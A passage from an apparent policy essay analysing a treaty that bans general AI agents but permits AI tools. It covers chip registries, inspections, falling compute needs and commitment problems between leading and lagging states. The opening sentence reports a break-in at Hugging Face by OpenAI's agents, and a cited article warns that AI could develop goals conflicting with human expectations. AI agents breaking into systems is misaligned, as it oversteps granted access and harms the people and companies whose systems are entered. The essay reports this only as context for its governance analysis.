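A week later, the website of *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, carried a commentary on the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who should take the blame if AI gets out of control?"), Zhong (2026) described a growing view that the risk of losing control of AI is real, and cited the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that humans lose control completely. But Zhong insisted that the answer was to govern AI faster, and certainly not to refuse to develop it. Zhong also faulted America's market-led policy for putting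 too little emphasis on safety.

China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, described different worries in an article published in September. According to NDTV Profit's *China Spy Chief Warns Of AI Risks As Anthropic CEO Urges Brakes*, he was concerned mainly with political control, foreign threats and strategic rivalry. He warned that countries with an advantage in AI might use national security to justify technology controls and might "monopolize" industry standards. Amodei had called for a slower pace the day before, but Chen's article did not mention the proposal. A minister with these concerns would probably suspect that a tool-only treaty was another way for the leading country to preserve its advantage.

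A few days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, *Qiushi* published an article warning about AI's threat to human survival. According to jacquesthibs, it said that AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion", which usually means a period in which AI rapidly improves itself. Matt Sheehan, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But the article does not call for a slowdown, and jacquesthibs notes that some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. Chinese developers openly say they want AI that improves itself, and one of them, Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

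The *Qiushi* article comes close to the belief that Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to hold, but a government could hold that belief and still trust its own controls more than its rival's. It would then have good reason to want a treaty that restrained its rival, but would still be tempted to cheat by building a general agent that it thought it could manage.

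## Whether a secret project would be found in time

Premise 4 is that a lagging state could build a general agent before anyone stopped it, so its breakout time has to be shorter than the time other states need to discover the project and respond.

### How a legal tool industry complicates inspection

A data centre used to design drugs has the same kind of chips as one used to train a general agent, and the engineers at both have many of the same skills. A country with a large tool industry therefore has much of what it would need to break the treaty, and its breakout time is short even if its government has never considered cheating. An inspector who counted the country's chips and engineers couldn't tell whether the government was hedging or just wanted good tools.

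Arms control negotiators have faced this problem before. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compared 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Civilian nuclear work is hard to distinguish from weapons work, but states have accepted intensive inspections because it is a niche activity, and inspectors who visit a nuclear plant learn little about the rest of the country. Drones and cyber weapons are also hard to distinguish from civilian products, but they are used almost everywhere. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" and found that states had failed to agree on limits for almost every technology in it.

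AI probably belongs in the dead zone too. Vaynman and Volpe point out that a slow conversion from civilian to military use gives other states longer to notice it. But a data centre might switch from tools to a general agent with new software and no construction. AI is easier to inspect in one respect, because large training runs need thousands of expensive, specialised chips that inspectors can count.

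The treaty's design also affects how much inspectors have to find out. Under the frozen frontier, they mainly have to confirm that nobody is training a large model. Scher and colleagues explain that training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could require slow connections and still let people use existing AI. Under open tools, states could train large tools, so fast connections would have to be legal and inspectors would need to know what each training run was for. The open-tools design is therefore harder to verify, though it gives a lagging state more chance to catch up.

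### Keeping the chips or dismantling them

A treaty could avoid some of these problems by removing the hardware. Scher and colleagues estimate that if countries decommissioned their AI chips and the industry that makes them, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others time to intervene. If the chips remained, a defector might be able to act quickly. Scher and colleagues still prefer to keep the chips, because people would otherwise lose the benefits of existing AI. They are optimistic that good monitoring and willingness to enforce the agreement would be enough, but concede that they may not have found the best balance.

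Their draft includes intermediate measures. Owners would keep large groups of chips at declared sites, where other states could watch them and disable them if necessary. Operators would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors couldn't verify. The Executive Council could also limit yearly chip production to prevent stockpiling. Since AI chips typically last only a few years, a strict limit would gradually shrink the stock without destroying any chips.

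Dismantling the chips would defeat much of the purpose of a tool-only treaty, because the most valuable tools need them. The leading state would also lose far more computing power than the lagging one. A lagging state might welcome the resulting equality, but the leader would have a strong reason to refuse.

The draft's rules on chipmaking machines show how concern about breakout can produce lock-in. Members could normally sell each other AI chips, but each transfer of the machines that make them would need the Council's consensus. Scher and colleagues worry that a country could join, build a chip industry and then withdraw. The consensus rule would let the United States keep denying China the most advanced machines for as long as the treaty lasted.

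### What inspectors and intelligence agencies could establish

Under MIRI's draft, members would have 120 days to register every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, and would update the register at least every 90 days. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, which is feasible because TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors for AI chips. The register would show where the declared chips are, but it couldn't prove that a country had declared all of them. In China, smuggling would make even an honest count difficult.

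The danger from undeclared chips depends on their number. The table uses the training speeds in MIRI's draft. Nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a general agent, so the table uses a hypothetical figure of 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the draft's upper threshold.

| Chips (H100 equivalents) | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP | Scher and colleagues' view of finding them |
|---|---|---|---|
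| 100,000 | 3 hours | 4 months | Easy |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3.2 years | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | 320 years | Perhaps quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 2 years | 2,000 years | Likely to be challenging |

A thousand undeclared chips could exceed MIRI's limit in less than two weeks, and intelligence agencies might not find them. But training the hypothetical agent on that many chips would take decades, and a state that wanted it within a year would need more than 30,000. Each H100 draws about 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home, so a site of that size would use as much electricity as a large town.

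At declared sites, inspectors could install cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun samples of the declared work to check that the operator had described it truthfully. These checks could show whether a site was training a large model, but would reveal less about what a finished model was doing. Scher and colleagues think it is much harder to verify that an existing AI isn't doing forbidden research than that nobody is creating a new one. In August 2025, they thought existing models were too weak for this difficulty to matter much. Anthropic's figures on Claude's current share of the company's research suggest that inspectors would soon have to deal with it.

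Inspectors would also interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in companies that used to develop frontier AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to frontier work. If many of them left without explanation, other governments could notice. Interviews couldn't rule out a few researchers working on a new method with ordinary computers. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) describes these checks as a "kitchen sink approach" and says he isn't sure they would work. He also expects small data centres to be hard to find.

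Whistleblowers could reveal a project that satellites had missed. The draft would require members to protect them from retaliation and offer them asylum. Even so, a lack of reports would prove little, especially in a country where researchers feared that their government would punish their families.

Each country's intelligence agencies would add evidence that the inspected state couldn't withhold. The draft would forbid members from interfering with satellites and other remote monitoring. Agencies could probably find large data centres but might not learn what happened inside a military one.

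A member could request a challenge inspection of a site it suspected. The host country would have to open the site within 24 hours of the Council's call, and could face up to 20 inspections a year. But the Council has to approve each inspection by consensus, so China could block inspections of its own sites, although a veto would look suspicious. The procedure would work best against states outside the Council, but the argument for defection is strongest for China.

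### How falling computing needs erode a fixed limit

Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the computation needed for a given capability. If that continues, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today will take about 4 × 10^21 FLOP in five years (10^24 ÷ 3^5). Sixteen H100s could complete a training run of that size in three days, and MIRI's draft would not require anyone to report it.

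The threefold figure comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues. According to MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), their data cover 2012 to 2023 and focus on pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of general data. MIRI's analysis covers 2023 to 2025, includes later stages of training and gives a yearly gain of 16- to 60-fold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two figures similar to Ho's, an estimate of about threefold by Gundlach and others and a guess of about fourfold by Amodei. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the gain at several-fold a year and possibly tenfold or more.

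| Yearly gain | Basis | FLOP needed after five years | Years until 10^22 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues | 4 × 10^21 | 4.2 |
| 4-fold | Amodei | 1 × 10^21 | 3.3 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's higher possibility | 1 × 10^19 | 2.0 |
| 16-fold | MIRI, low | 1 × 10^18 | 1.7 |
| 60-fold | MIRI, high | 1 × 10^15 | 1.1 |

The five-year figure in the last row is absurd, since a single H100 can perform 10^15 operations in about a second. A 60-fold annual gain might hold for one or two unusual years, but it can't continue for five.

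The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI's figure describes how little computation developers need to match a capability that somebody has already reached. Copying and distillation reduce that amount. The estimates also depend on which models researchers study. *Selection bias in observational estimates of algorithmic progress* shows that researchers will underestimate progress if the developers with the best algorithms also use the most computation, and overestimate it if those developers use less than others. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten.

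The catch-up rate can be used to estimate how quickly small training runs could reproduce existing models. It is less useful for a secret general agent, because the builders would have no finished agent to copy. The lower estimates are probably more relevant to them, but even those would shorten training considerably. In the earlier example, 10,000 chips would need 3.2 years to train the hypothetical agent, but about six weeks after three years of threefold annual gains.

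Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as computation, because steady research progress would force inspectors to monitor ever smaller groups of chips. Eventually governments would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it were possible. They also fear sudden advances. The transformer design alone cut computing needs by a factor of about seven, equal to two years of ordinary progress, and another such discovery could come with little warning. A different way of building AI might need few specialised chips.

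A research ban would be hard to apply in a country that makes AI tools. Epoch AI thinks most recent gains may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. If so, the ban would have to cover some methods of choosing and producing data, and developers of permitted tools use such methods all the time.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

A state could reassure its rivals by letting inspectors go anywhere. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why states seldom do so. Inspectors who can tell whether a state is secretly arming may also learn how to attack it. An agreement needs enough transparency to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state gains a large military advantage, and sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions.

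In their model, one state can arm and another watches it. Arming costs *k* in each period and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the other state still notices the attempt with probability τ. An agreement without inspections can last if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here *S* is the largest reward the watching state could offer for compliance and withdraw after cheating, and *G* is how much better off the arming state would be if it succeeded than if it were caught and punished. The factor δ slightly discounts future payoffs. The left side is what a cheater expects to lose, and the right side is what it expects to gain.

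Suppose that λ is 0.1, *S* is 1, *G* is 5 and *k* is 0.1, and ignore δ. The expected gain from cheating is 0.1 × 5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so the agreement can last only if τ is at least one third. If satellites and spies give a τ of 0.2, the state will cheat. Inspections that raised τ to 0.5 would deter it, but the watching state might also learn so much from them that it would do better to break the agreement and attack.

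Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though it had nothing to hide, because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Iraq never reassured the outside world, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, while France wanted them to be sure Germany remained weaker. The great powers had more success in limiting large warships, which spies could count without any state opening its shipyards to inspectors. During the Cold War, most agreements between the superpowers likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

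A lagging state would face the same trade-off if a rival with better tools inspected its laboratories. MIRI's draft would require the state to report the location of every large group of chips. Scher and colleagues see an advantage in such sites being easier to watch and disable, but a state that feared an attack would see the reported locations as a list of targets. The state would also have to show inspectors all the code and data for any monitored training run. The treaty's technical body would pass everything it learned to the United States and China, so a middle power would be exposing itself to both. The risk is greater if the rival is ahead in cyber tools, because it could make more use of what it learned about the state's computers.

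The leader would have a different worry, that inspectors from the lagging state might learn how its best tools work. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information. Equal inspections could therefore help a lagging state catch up technically while making that state more vulnerable to attack.

Some measures would ease the trade-off. MIRI's draft lets sensitive sites rely more on automated checks and admit fewer foreign inspectors, and it forbids inspectors from removing data. The security processors that Aarne and Petrie study might one day confirm that chips had followed the rules without revealing what they computed. But a military data centre with lighter inspections is where a rival would most suspect a secret project. A more modest treaty could follow the example of the warships and limit only data centres large enough for each side to monitor from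 outside, but it would miss smaller ones.

### Detection and response against breakout time

A lagging state could defect openly by expelling the inspectors and using its declared data centres. Other governments would know almost at once, but they would have about four months to stop the state before it could train the hypothetical agent with 100,000 chips.

A hidden project would probably have fewer chips and take longer than an open one, which would give others more chances to find it. If they had a 3% chance of discovering it each month and then needed four months to stop it, any discovery in the project's last four months would come too late.

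| Breakout time | Months in which discovery is useful | Chance that others stop the project |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 | 6% |
| 12 months | 8 | 22% |
| 24 months | 20 | 46% |
| 10 years, after dismantling | 116 | 97% |

With the illustrative values used earlier, defection is no longer worthwhile once this chance exceeds about 24%. Weak monitoring would therefore deter a two-year project but not quite a one-year project. Deterring a six-month project would require a monthly chance of discovery of about 13%. If falling computing needs shortened breakout time from two years to six months, inspectors would have to become more than four times as good at finding projects to deter defection.

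Four months may also be too short for the response. MIRI's draft gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and another few days to explain itself, but enforcement could take much longer. Sanctions didn't stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons. A government might also hesitate to publish its evidence, because this could reveal how it found the project and make the next one harder to detect.

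Military force would be quicker. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and a middle power with a secret AI project could expect similar strikes. It would also depend on imported chips. For both reasons, premise 4 is weak for most middle powers.

Bombing data centres in China would risk nuclear war, so the leader might respond by building its own general agent. Its response time would then be its own breakout time. If that were 12 months, the leader would have a 31% chance of discovering a two-year project early enough to finish first. It could catch up with a one-year project only if it discovered the project on the first day.

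## Shifting power and promises that cannot be trusted

A treaty could suit both states when they sign it and still collapse because one of them expects to be much weaker later. Suppose the leading state promises to share the benefits of its tools fairly and never to use them for coercion. Ten years later, it may be so much stronger that nobody can make it keep its word. A lagging state that foresees this might defect early, while it still has a reasonable chance of success. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a bargain that both sides prefer fails because one of them will later be able, and tempted, to break it.

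### Why states can't always keep a bargain they both want

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why governments that count the costs of war still fight. War destroys lives and property, so some settlement should always leave both sides better off than fighting. His main answers are that governments hide or exaggerate their strength, and that no higher authority can hold them to a deal. The lack of an enforcer matters even if each government knows exactly how strong the other is and what it wants.

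A declining state may therefore start a preventive war, a war to stop a rival from growing stronger. In Fearon's account, it attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once the rival can demand more, even if it doesn't expect the rival to invade. German leaders in 1914 worried about Russia's growing army in this way. Russia could have promised not to press Austria-Hungary too hard in the Balkans, but a stronger Russia would have had every reason to press anyway, so Germany had little reason to trust such a promise. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the war by itself, but he thinks it made Berlin much more willing to risk one.

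It is hard to say how often the problem has led to war. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* points out that a statistical test needs a measure of how leaders expected their power to change, which records of actual power don't provide.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to AI and claims that commitment problems add significantly to the risk of war before one state builds superintelligence. Under a tool-only treaty, a declining state could build a forbidden general agent instead of going to war.

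### A simplified model

In this adaptation of Fearon's model, two states divide a benefit worth 1 every year. The benefit stands for everything they compete over, such as trade, influence and security. The lagging state can accept a bargain or defect to build a general agent. In Fearon's original model, the alternative to a bargain is war, and the winner takes the whole benefit from then on.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
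|---|---|---|
| p1 | Lagging state's strength now: its chance of winning everything if it acts this year | 0.4 |
| p2 | Its strength from next year onwards | 0.2 or 0.35 |
| c | Cost of acting, spread over every later year | 0.1 |
| δ | Value today of receiving 1 next year | 0.9 |

A payment of *y* every year is worth *y* + δ*y* + δ²*y* and so on, which adds up to *y*/(1 − δ). With δ at 0.9, that is ten times the yearly payment. If the lagging state acts now, it expects p1 − c a year, so acting is worth

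(p1 − c)/(1 − δ) = (0.4 − 0.1)/0.1 = 3.0

The leader can try to buy it off. The most it can give this year is the whole benefit, 1. From next year, the leader will offer only just enough to stop the lagging state from acting then, which is p2 − c a year. It could promise more, but it would have no reason to keep the promise. These payments begin a year from now, so the best bargain is worth

1 + δ(p2 − c)/(1 − δ)

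If the lagging state's strength is about to fall to 0.2, the best bargain is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.1/0.1 = 1.9 to it. Acting is worth 3.0, so no bargain can hold the state back. If its strength will fall only to 0.35, the best bargain is worth 3.25 and the treaty can survive.

Both states do worse when the bargain fails. If the lagging state acts, it expects 3.0, and the leader, with a 60% chance of winning and the same costs, expects 5.0. If they divided the benefit 40 to 60 every year, the lagging state would get 4.0 and the leader 6.0. The lagging state rejects this split because it doesn't believe the leader will still give it 40% when its own strength is only 0.2.

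The figure of 1.9 depends on Fearon's assumption that the state gaining strength dictates the terms. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, uses a looser limit, under which the stronger state can credibly promise any terms that leave it at least as well off as acting would. At a strength of 0.8, the leader could secure 0.7 a year by acting, so it might leave the other 0.3 to the lagging state. The best bargain is then worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.3/0.1 = 3.7, and the treaty can hold when the lagging state's strength falls to 0.2. It still fails if that strength falls to 0.1, because the best bargain is then worth only 2.8.

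Powell's general rule is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides together save by not fighting. If a treaty gave the lagging state a veto, as MIRI's draft would give China, the outcome might be closer to Powell's limit than to Fearon's, at least while the leader respected the veto.

### Why speed matters more than the size of the gap

A large but constant gap doesn't break the bargain. A state whose strength stayed at 0.2 could get 0.1 a year by acting, so it would accept any treaty that gave it at least that much. The danger is a rapid fall in strength. The table uses Fearon's assumption to show the smallest share of each year's benefit that would keep the lagging state from acting if its strength fell from 0.4 to 0.2 in one year or in four.

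| Year | Strength after a sudden fall | Share needed | Strength during a gradual fall | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 2.10 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 5 and later | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The lagging state ends up equally weak whether its strength falls suddenly or gradually. Before a sudden fall, the leader would have to hand over more than twice that year's total benefit, which is impossible. If the fall is gradual, the leader can compensate the lagging state each year for the strength it is about to lose.

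Real governments would find even the gradual bargain hard to carry out. The leader would have to give most of the benefit to a weaker rival for four years, and its voters or officials might not accept that. The model also assumes that the states can divide the benefit in any proportion, but military security is difficult to hand over in yearly portions.

### Tools that weaken the lagging state over time

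The leader's tools could reduce p2 by making a secret project easier to find or sabotage. If conversion is high, they could also reduce it by helping the leader build its own agent sooner in response. This could happen even if the leader doesn't break the treaty or intend any harm.

This may happen too slowly to matter. In the earlier example, tools grow by 40% a year in the leading state and 30% in the lagging one, so the lagging state loses about 7% of its relative position each year. If its strength fell in proportion, it would go from 0.40 to about 0.37 in the first year, and the best bargain would be worth about 3.4. The lagging state would then have no reason to rush. It would have a reason if it expected the leader to jump ahead, for example because the leader's tools were about to automate much of AI research.

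A lagging state's strength might even rise over time, because a secret project becomes easier to hide as computing needs fall, and a leader that complies with the treaty gradually loses know-how. The commitment problem gives the lagging state a reason to defect early only if it thinks its chances are getting worse.

A nuclear-armed state's bargaining position might not get much worse. Fearon later argued, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that AGI won't end mutual vulnerability to nuclear weapons. If he is right, such a state should keep some minimum of bargaining power, at least on questions of survival.

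### A secret project that threatens to weaken the leader

The leader can have the same fear about a lagging state. If that state is secretly building a general agent, the leader's strength could drop abruptly once the agent works. No payment can offset a shift that sudden, so the leader might attack the project or leave the treaty to build its own agent.

Earlier theory mostly treated power shifts as a by-product of economic growth. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue that most large, rapid shifts come from deliberate military investment. In their model, peace holds if rivals can see the investment perfectly, because the threat of preventive war deters the investment. When a state can invest in secret, it may hope to finish a weapon before its rival finds out. The rival knows this and may strike without conclusive evidence.

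The argument relies on a delay between a state's new investments and the strength they add, which gives its rival an opportunity to attack first. A reply on the political science blog Duck of Minerva identifies this delay as the article's main innovation. A training run that takes months creates the same kind of opportunity.

An innocent state can suffer too, because its rivals have little reason to believe its denials. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* uses the example of Iran, which says that its nuclear programme is peaceful. Iran would say this whether or not it was true, so its rivals learn little from the statement. Debs and Monteiro interpret the 2003 invasion of Iraq with the same model. A lagging state with large, legal data centres for its tools would be in a similar position if it denied secretly building AI agents.

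We can use the simplified model to calculate how strongly the leader must suspect a project before it does better to act against it. Suppose the leader gets 0.6 a year under the treaty, worth 6.0 in total. If it acts, it can expect 0.5 a year after costs, or 5.0 in total, whether or not the project exists. If it waits and the project is real, it gets 0.6 this year, but its strength then falls to 0.3 and it can secure only 0.2 a year, for a total of 2.4. The leader does better to act once it thinks the project is more than about 28% likely to be real. If the costs of acting doubled, the threshold would rise to about 44%.

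Imperfect inspections could therefore prevent a breakdown. Suppose the leader thinks a secret project is 40% likely and sends inspectors who would miss half of all such projects. If they find nothing, the leader's estimate should fall to 25%, just below the threshold.

Inspections do much less to ease the lagging state's fear of decline. Even if inspectors could see the leader's tools improving every month, the lagging state would still expect to be weaker in ten years. Debs and Monteiro's threat of punishment doesn't help the lagging state either, because a tool-only treaty permits the investment that causes its decline.

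Other writers disagree about whether a faster AI race would make such fears better or worse. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period before AGI when governments are unsure what their rivals can do, and that a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed is dangerous because it makes companies and governments cut corners on safety. Powell's rule gives another reason to worry about speed, since even a perfectly visible shift can make a bargain fail if it is fast enough. But Kreps's point fits the leader's problem well, because a treaty that bans general agents could prolong the period in which nobody is sure who is secretly building one.

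### How the two fears feed each other

If a lagging state worried about its decline starts hedging, the leader could mistake this for a secret project. If the leader then tightened export controls or prepared to build its own agent, the lagging state's prospects would get worse, and defecting early would look more attractive. Both governments could come to the point of breaking the treaty while still preferring that it survive.

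An advantage in moving first would make the problem worse. Fearon compares this situation to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose that whichever state breaks the treaty first has a 65% chance of winning the race that follows, and that racing does each state harm equal to 0.1 of the total benefit. Each then needs at least 0.55 of the benefit to make compliance worthwhile, which adds up to 1.10, so no division can satisfy both. If moving first gave no advantage between otherwise equal states, each would need only 0.40, leaving 0.20 to spare. Quick detection helps, as in Aarne and Petrie's stability model, because it shortens the first defector's head start.

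High costs can also preserve the treaty. If acting cost the lagging state 0.3 a year instead of 0.1, acting would be worth only 1.0. The leader could match that with one year's benefit, however far the lagging state's strength was about to fall. For a state considering a general agent, these costs include sanctions, military strikes and the risk of losing control of the agent. The costs of sabotage may be much lower. Mueller points out in the same collection that cyberattacks, assassinations and other covert attacks on AI projects could be hard to trace, which makes them harder to deter by threatening retaliation. A leader that expected to escape blame might act on weaker evidence.

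The treaty can also survive if something makes the leader's future promises enforceable. In the example with a sudden fall to 0.2, suppose the lagging state receives 0.4 this year. It will stay if it can count on about 0.29 a year afterwards, because 0.4 + 9 × 0.29 is about 3.0. The guarantee has to close most, but not all, of the gap between the 0.10 that the leader would choose to give and the 0.40 that the treaty promised.

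### Guarantees built into AI chips

Aarne and Petrie suggest enforcing such promises with the security processors mentioned earlier, which they call flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. Each AI chip would work alongside one of these processors inside a tamper-resistant casing. In the strictest version, the security processor would refuse any computation that broke agreed rules, and it would accept new rules only if all or most of the treaty's members had signed them cryptographically. A leader that regretted its promise couldn't delete the rule on its own. It could leave the system gradually by manufacturing ordinary chips, but other states would have time to react.

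The rules could support a balance-of-power guarantee, which keeps any state from getting too far ahead. They might cap model size, the data or computation used in training, or the abilities of finished models. States could also cap the total computing power in each other's data centres, which would only require tracking chips. A bolder option would let each bloc switch off much of the other's computing power. Aarne and Petrie don't expect states to use this veto regularly, but it would give a lagging state leverage to demand that the leader slow down or share technology.

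In the simplified model, a balance-of-power guarantee keeps p2 close to p1. That would address the lagging state's fear directly, but it would also limit tools the treaty was supposed to leave unrestricted. It might also be only partly effective, because better algorithms would gradually weaken the caps. Aarne and Petrie warn that a state with more chips could run more AI research assistants to find those algorithms. Capability tests would also have to withstand deliberate cheating, which is technically difficult.

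Under a sovereignty guarantee, the leader could keep growing but would promise not to threaten other states' survival. It might agree not to develop technology that undermined their nuclear deterrents, or not to deploy powerful new offensive weapons. One of Aarne and Petrie's most speculative ideas is a military drone whose AI can distinguish attack from defence and verifiably refuses to attack.

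This guarantee lets p2 fall but is meant to protect what the lagging state receives afterwards. However, although states can list today's threats to nuclear deterrence, such as advanced missile defence, detecting unforeseen ones might require monitoring a country's entire research system. By the time those threats appeared, the lagging state might be too weak to insist on the guarantee.

No internationally trusted version of the hardware exists. Aarne and Petrie think that existing commercial security chips would often be too weak, and that governments would worry about hidden flaws in each other's designs. Two rival blocs could each supply a processor for the device, which would lock itself if the processors' outputs differed. States would also have to watch the factories. If testers examined one device in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one from a batch of 1,000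 compromised devices.

Writing the rules might be harder than building the hardware. A chip would have to classify computations as dangerous or safe from technical information alone, although the harm often depends on what people later do with the results. A state could also secretly learn to disable the rules on its own chips, then refuse to sign any change to them, so that only its rivals remained bound.

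Partly for this reason, Aarne and Petrie think an agreement that only verified compliance would probably be more stable, since a state that caught another cheating could leave at once. But the leader could also leave at once, so such an agreement doesn't solve the commitment problem. It relies on the leader fearing how others would respond, and a much weaker lagging state might no longer be able to do anything the leader feared.

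### Showing that the leader would hold back

A leader could instead try to convince its rivals that it would not use its power to dominate them. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest examine how the United States might do this. It should be easier for a leader with only tool AI than for the far more powerful country they mostly consider.

They argue that breaking a promise may do a country much less harm once AI has made it vastly richer and stronger. Governments also change, and even the same leaders may become more aggressive when domination comes within reach. In their model, a rival refrains from preventive war only if the chance that a restrained government will turn aggressive is no greater than the harm from war divided by the harm from domination. If domination would be ten times as bad as war, an 11% chance is enough for the rival to attack.

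Patell and Guest compare four ways in which a state can make its promise costly.

| Signal | When the leader pays | Possible use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that voters and other countries could punish it for breaking | A dominant state may not care about its reputation |
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | Money spent on making AI systems respect other states' sovereignty | An aggressive leader would pay it too |
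| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continued funding for the same research | An aggressive leader would pay it too |
| Reducible cost | At once, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | Valuable assets held by a third party | The assets may be worth less than domination |

An aggressive leader would accept sunk and instalment costs because it has the most to gain from avoiding a war until it is ready to dominate. Tying hands and reducible costs can change its behaviour only if it would lose more by breaking the promise than it would gain by dominating.

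Some measures could begin soon. Companies could write respect for sovereignty into the documents that specify how their AI systems should behave. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike, and the Defense Department could stop keeping AI-derived weapons programmes secret from most members of Congress who oversee it. Patell and Guest think each measure would probably be inadequate alone, though several together might be enough. They also warn that new rules for AI weapons could alarm rivals by suggesting that such weapons were coming.

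Patell and Guest's more ambitious proposals need institutions or technology that don't exist. The leader could keep many of its AI chips in a country it didn't control and use them remotely. The host could then seize or destroy the chips if the leader broke its promise. This would suit a tool-only treaty because the leader could keep running its permitted tools. But a powerful leader might take the chips back by force, and nobody knows how many it would have to keep abroad to make its promise credible. States could also build weapons that fire only in response to an attack, or switches that cut power to a country's military data centres if it strikes first. Both would depend on sensors that neither side could fool, and a false alarm from the switch could be disastrous. They consider it very unlikely that the United States would accept such limits today.

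They are more hopeful when rivals are uncertain. A lagging state may doubt that AI can deliver domination, that the leader will achieve it, or that the leader wants it. Reassurance then only has to reduce its fear enough to keep it from acting. The earlier calculation supports this, since a reliable 0.29 a year was enough to replace a promised 0.40.

*Hedging for Better Bets* offers another reason for hope. In its model, a declining state contains its rival in limited ways short of war, which makes it less profitable for a hostile rival to pretend to be friendly. The declining state can therefore trust cooperative behaviour more, even during a large power shift. A lagging state might hedge similarly by keeping some military and economic leverage after joining the treaty. The leader would have to tolerate this without mistaking it for preparation to defect.

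### Review and expiry clauses

A treaty with a fixed end date might be no safer for a lagging state than a permanent one, because it could move the commitment problem to that date. Suppose the treaty gives the lagging state 0.4 a year for four years while its strength gradually falls to 0.2, and the leader then renegotiates and offers 0.1. The treaty is worth about 2.0 to the lagging state, compared with 3.0 for acting at the start. Expiry would help a state that expected to catch up by the end date, but a state that expected to fall further behind would have a reason to defect before then.

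A review clause might work better if it had automatic consequences. The parties could measure the gap in tools every two years, and if it passed an agreed limit, the leader's computing cap would tighten without a new vote. They would have to agree on a measure, which they don't yet have for tools, and the leader could still refuse to comply. But the lagging state wouldn't have to bargain for every adjustment from a weaker position.

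The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a clause roughly like this. As Patell and Guest describe it, a participant could report a serious violation to the United Nations Security Council, and sanctions would return automatically unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. An AI treaty could likewise release the lagging state from some of its obligations, or cut off the leader's access to chips held abroad, unless a joint body voted to keep the existing terms. Patell and Guest are unsure whether anyone should be able to stop the punishment. A dominant state could abuse that power, but without it a false accusation could do great damage.

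Automatic consequences would also help with a problem Fearon identifies for the declining state. If that state could bind itself to fight later rather than accept harsher terms, the stronger state would gain nothing by demanding them, and the declining state would not need to act early. It can't normally make this threat believable, because once it is weak it will prefer to give in. A penalty that took effect without a new decision would make the threat more believable, if it still hurt the leader.

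Reassurance might only need to last for a limited time. Patell and Guest suggest that a leader could recover assets from a third party a fixed number of years after reaching some AI milestone, which would give its rivals time to catch up or negotiate. This would suit a lagging state whose own chip industry was improving, but a state that was still falling behind would face the same danger when the leader got its assets back. Aarne and Petrie also discuss making updates to a chip's rules expire, so members would have to keep renewing them.

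The treaty could also take effect in small steps. In Fearon's example, Finland refused in 1939 to give the Soviet Union a few small islands in the Gulf of Finland, partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to press for more, and war followed. According to Powell, in a later model by Fearon, states never fight over such concessions if each one changes their relative strength only slightly, but a concession that causes a jump, such as a vital mountain pass, can still lead to war. A lagging state might therefore agree to put its chips under inspection a few data centres at a time, while the leader accepted limits at the same pace. But no schedule could spread out the jump in power when a secret general agent first worked.

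## German rearmament under the Treaty of Versailles

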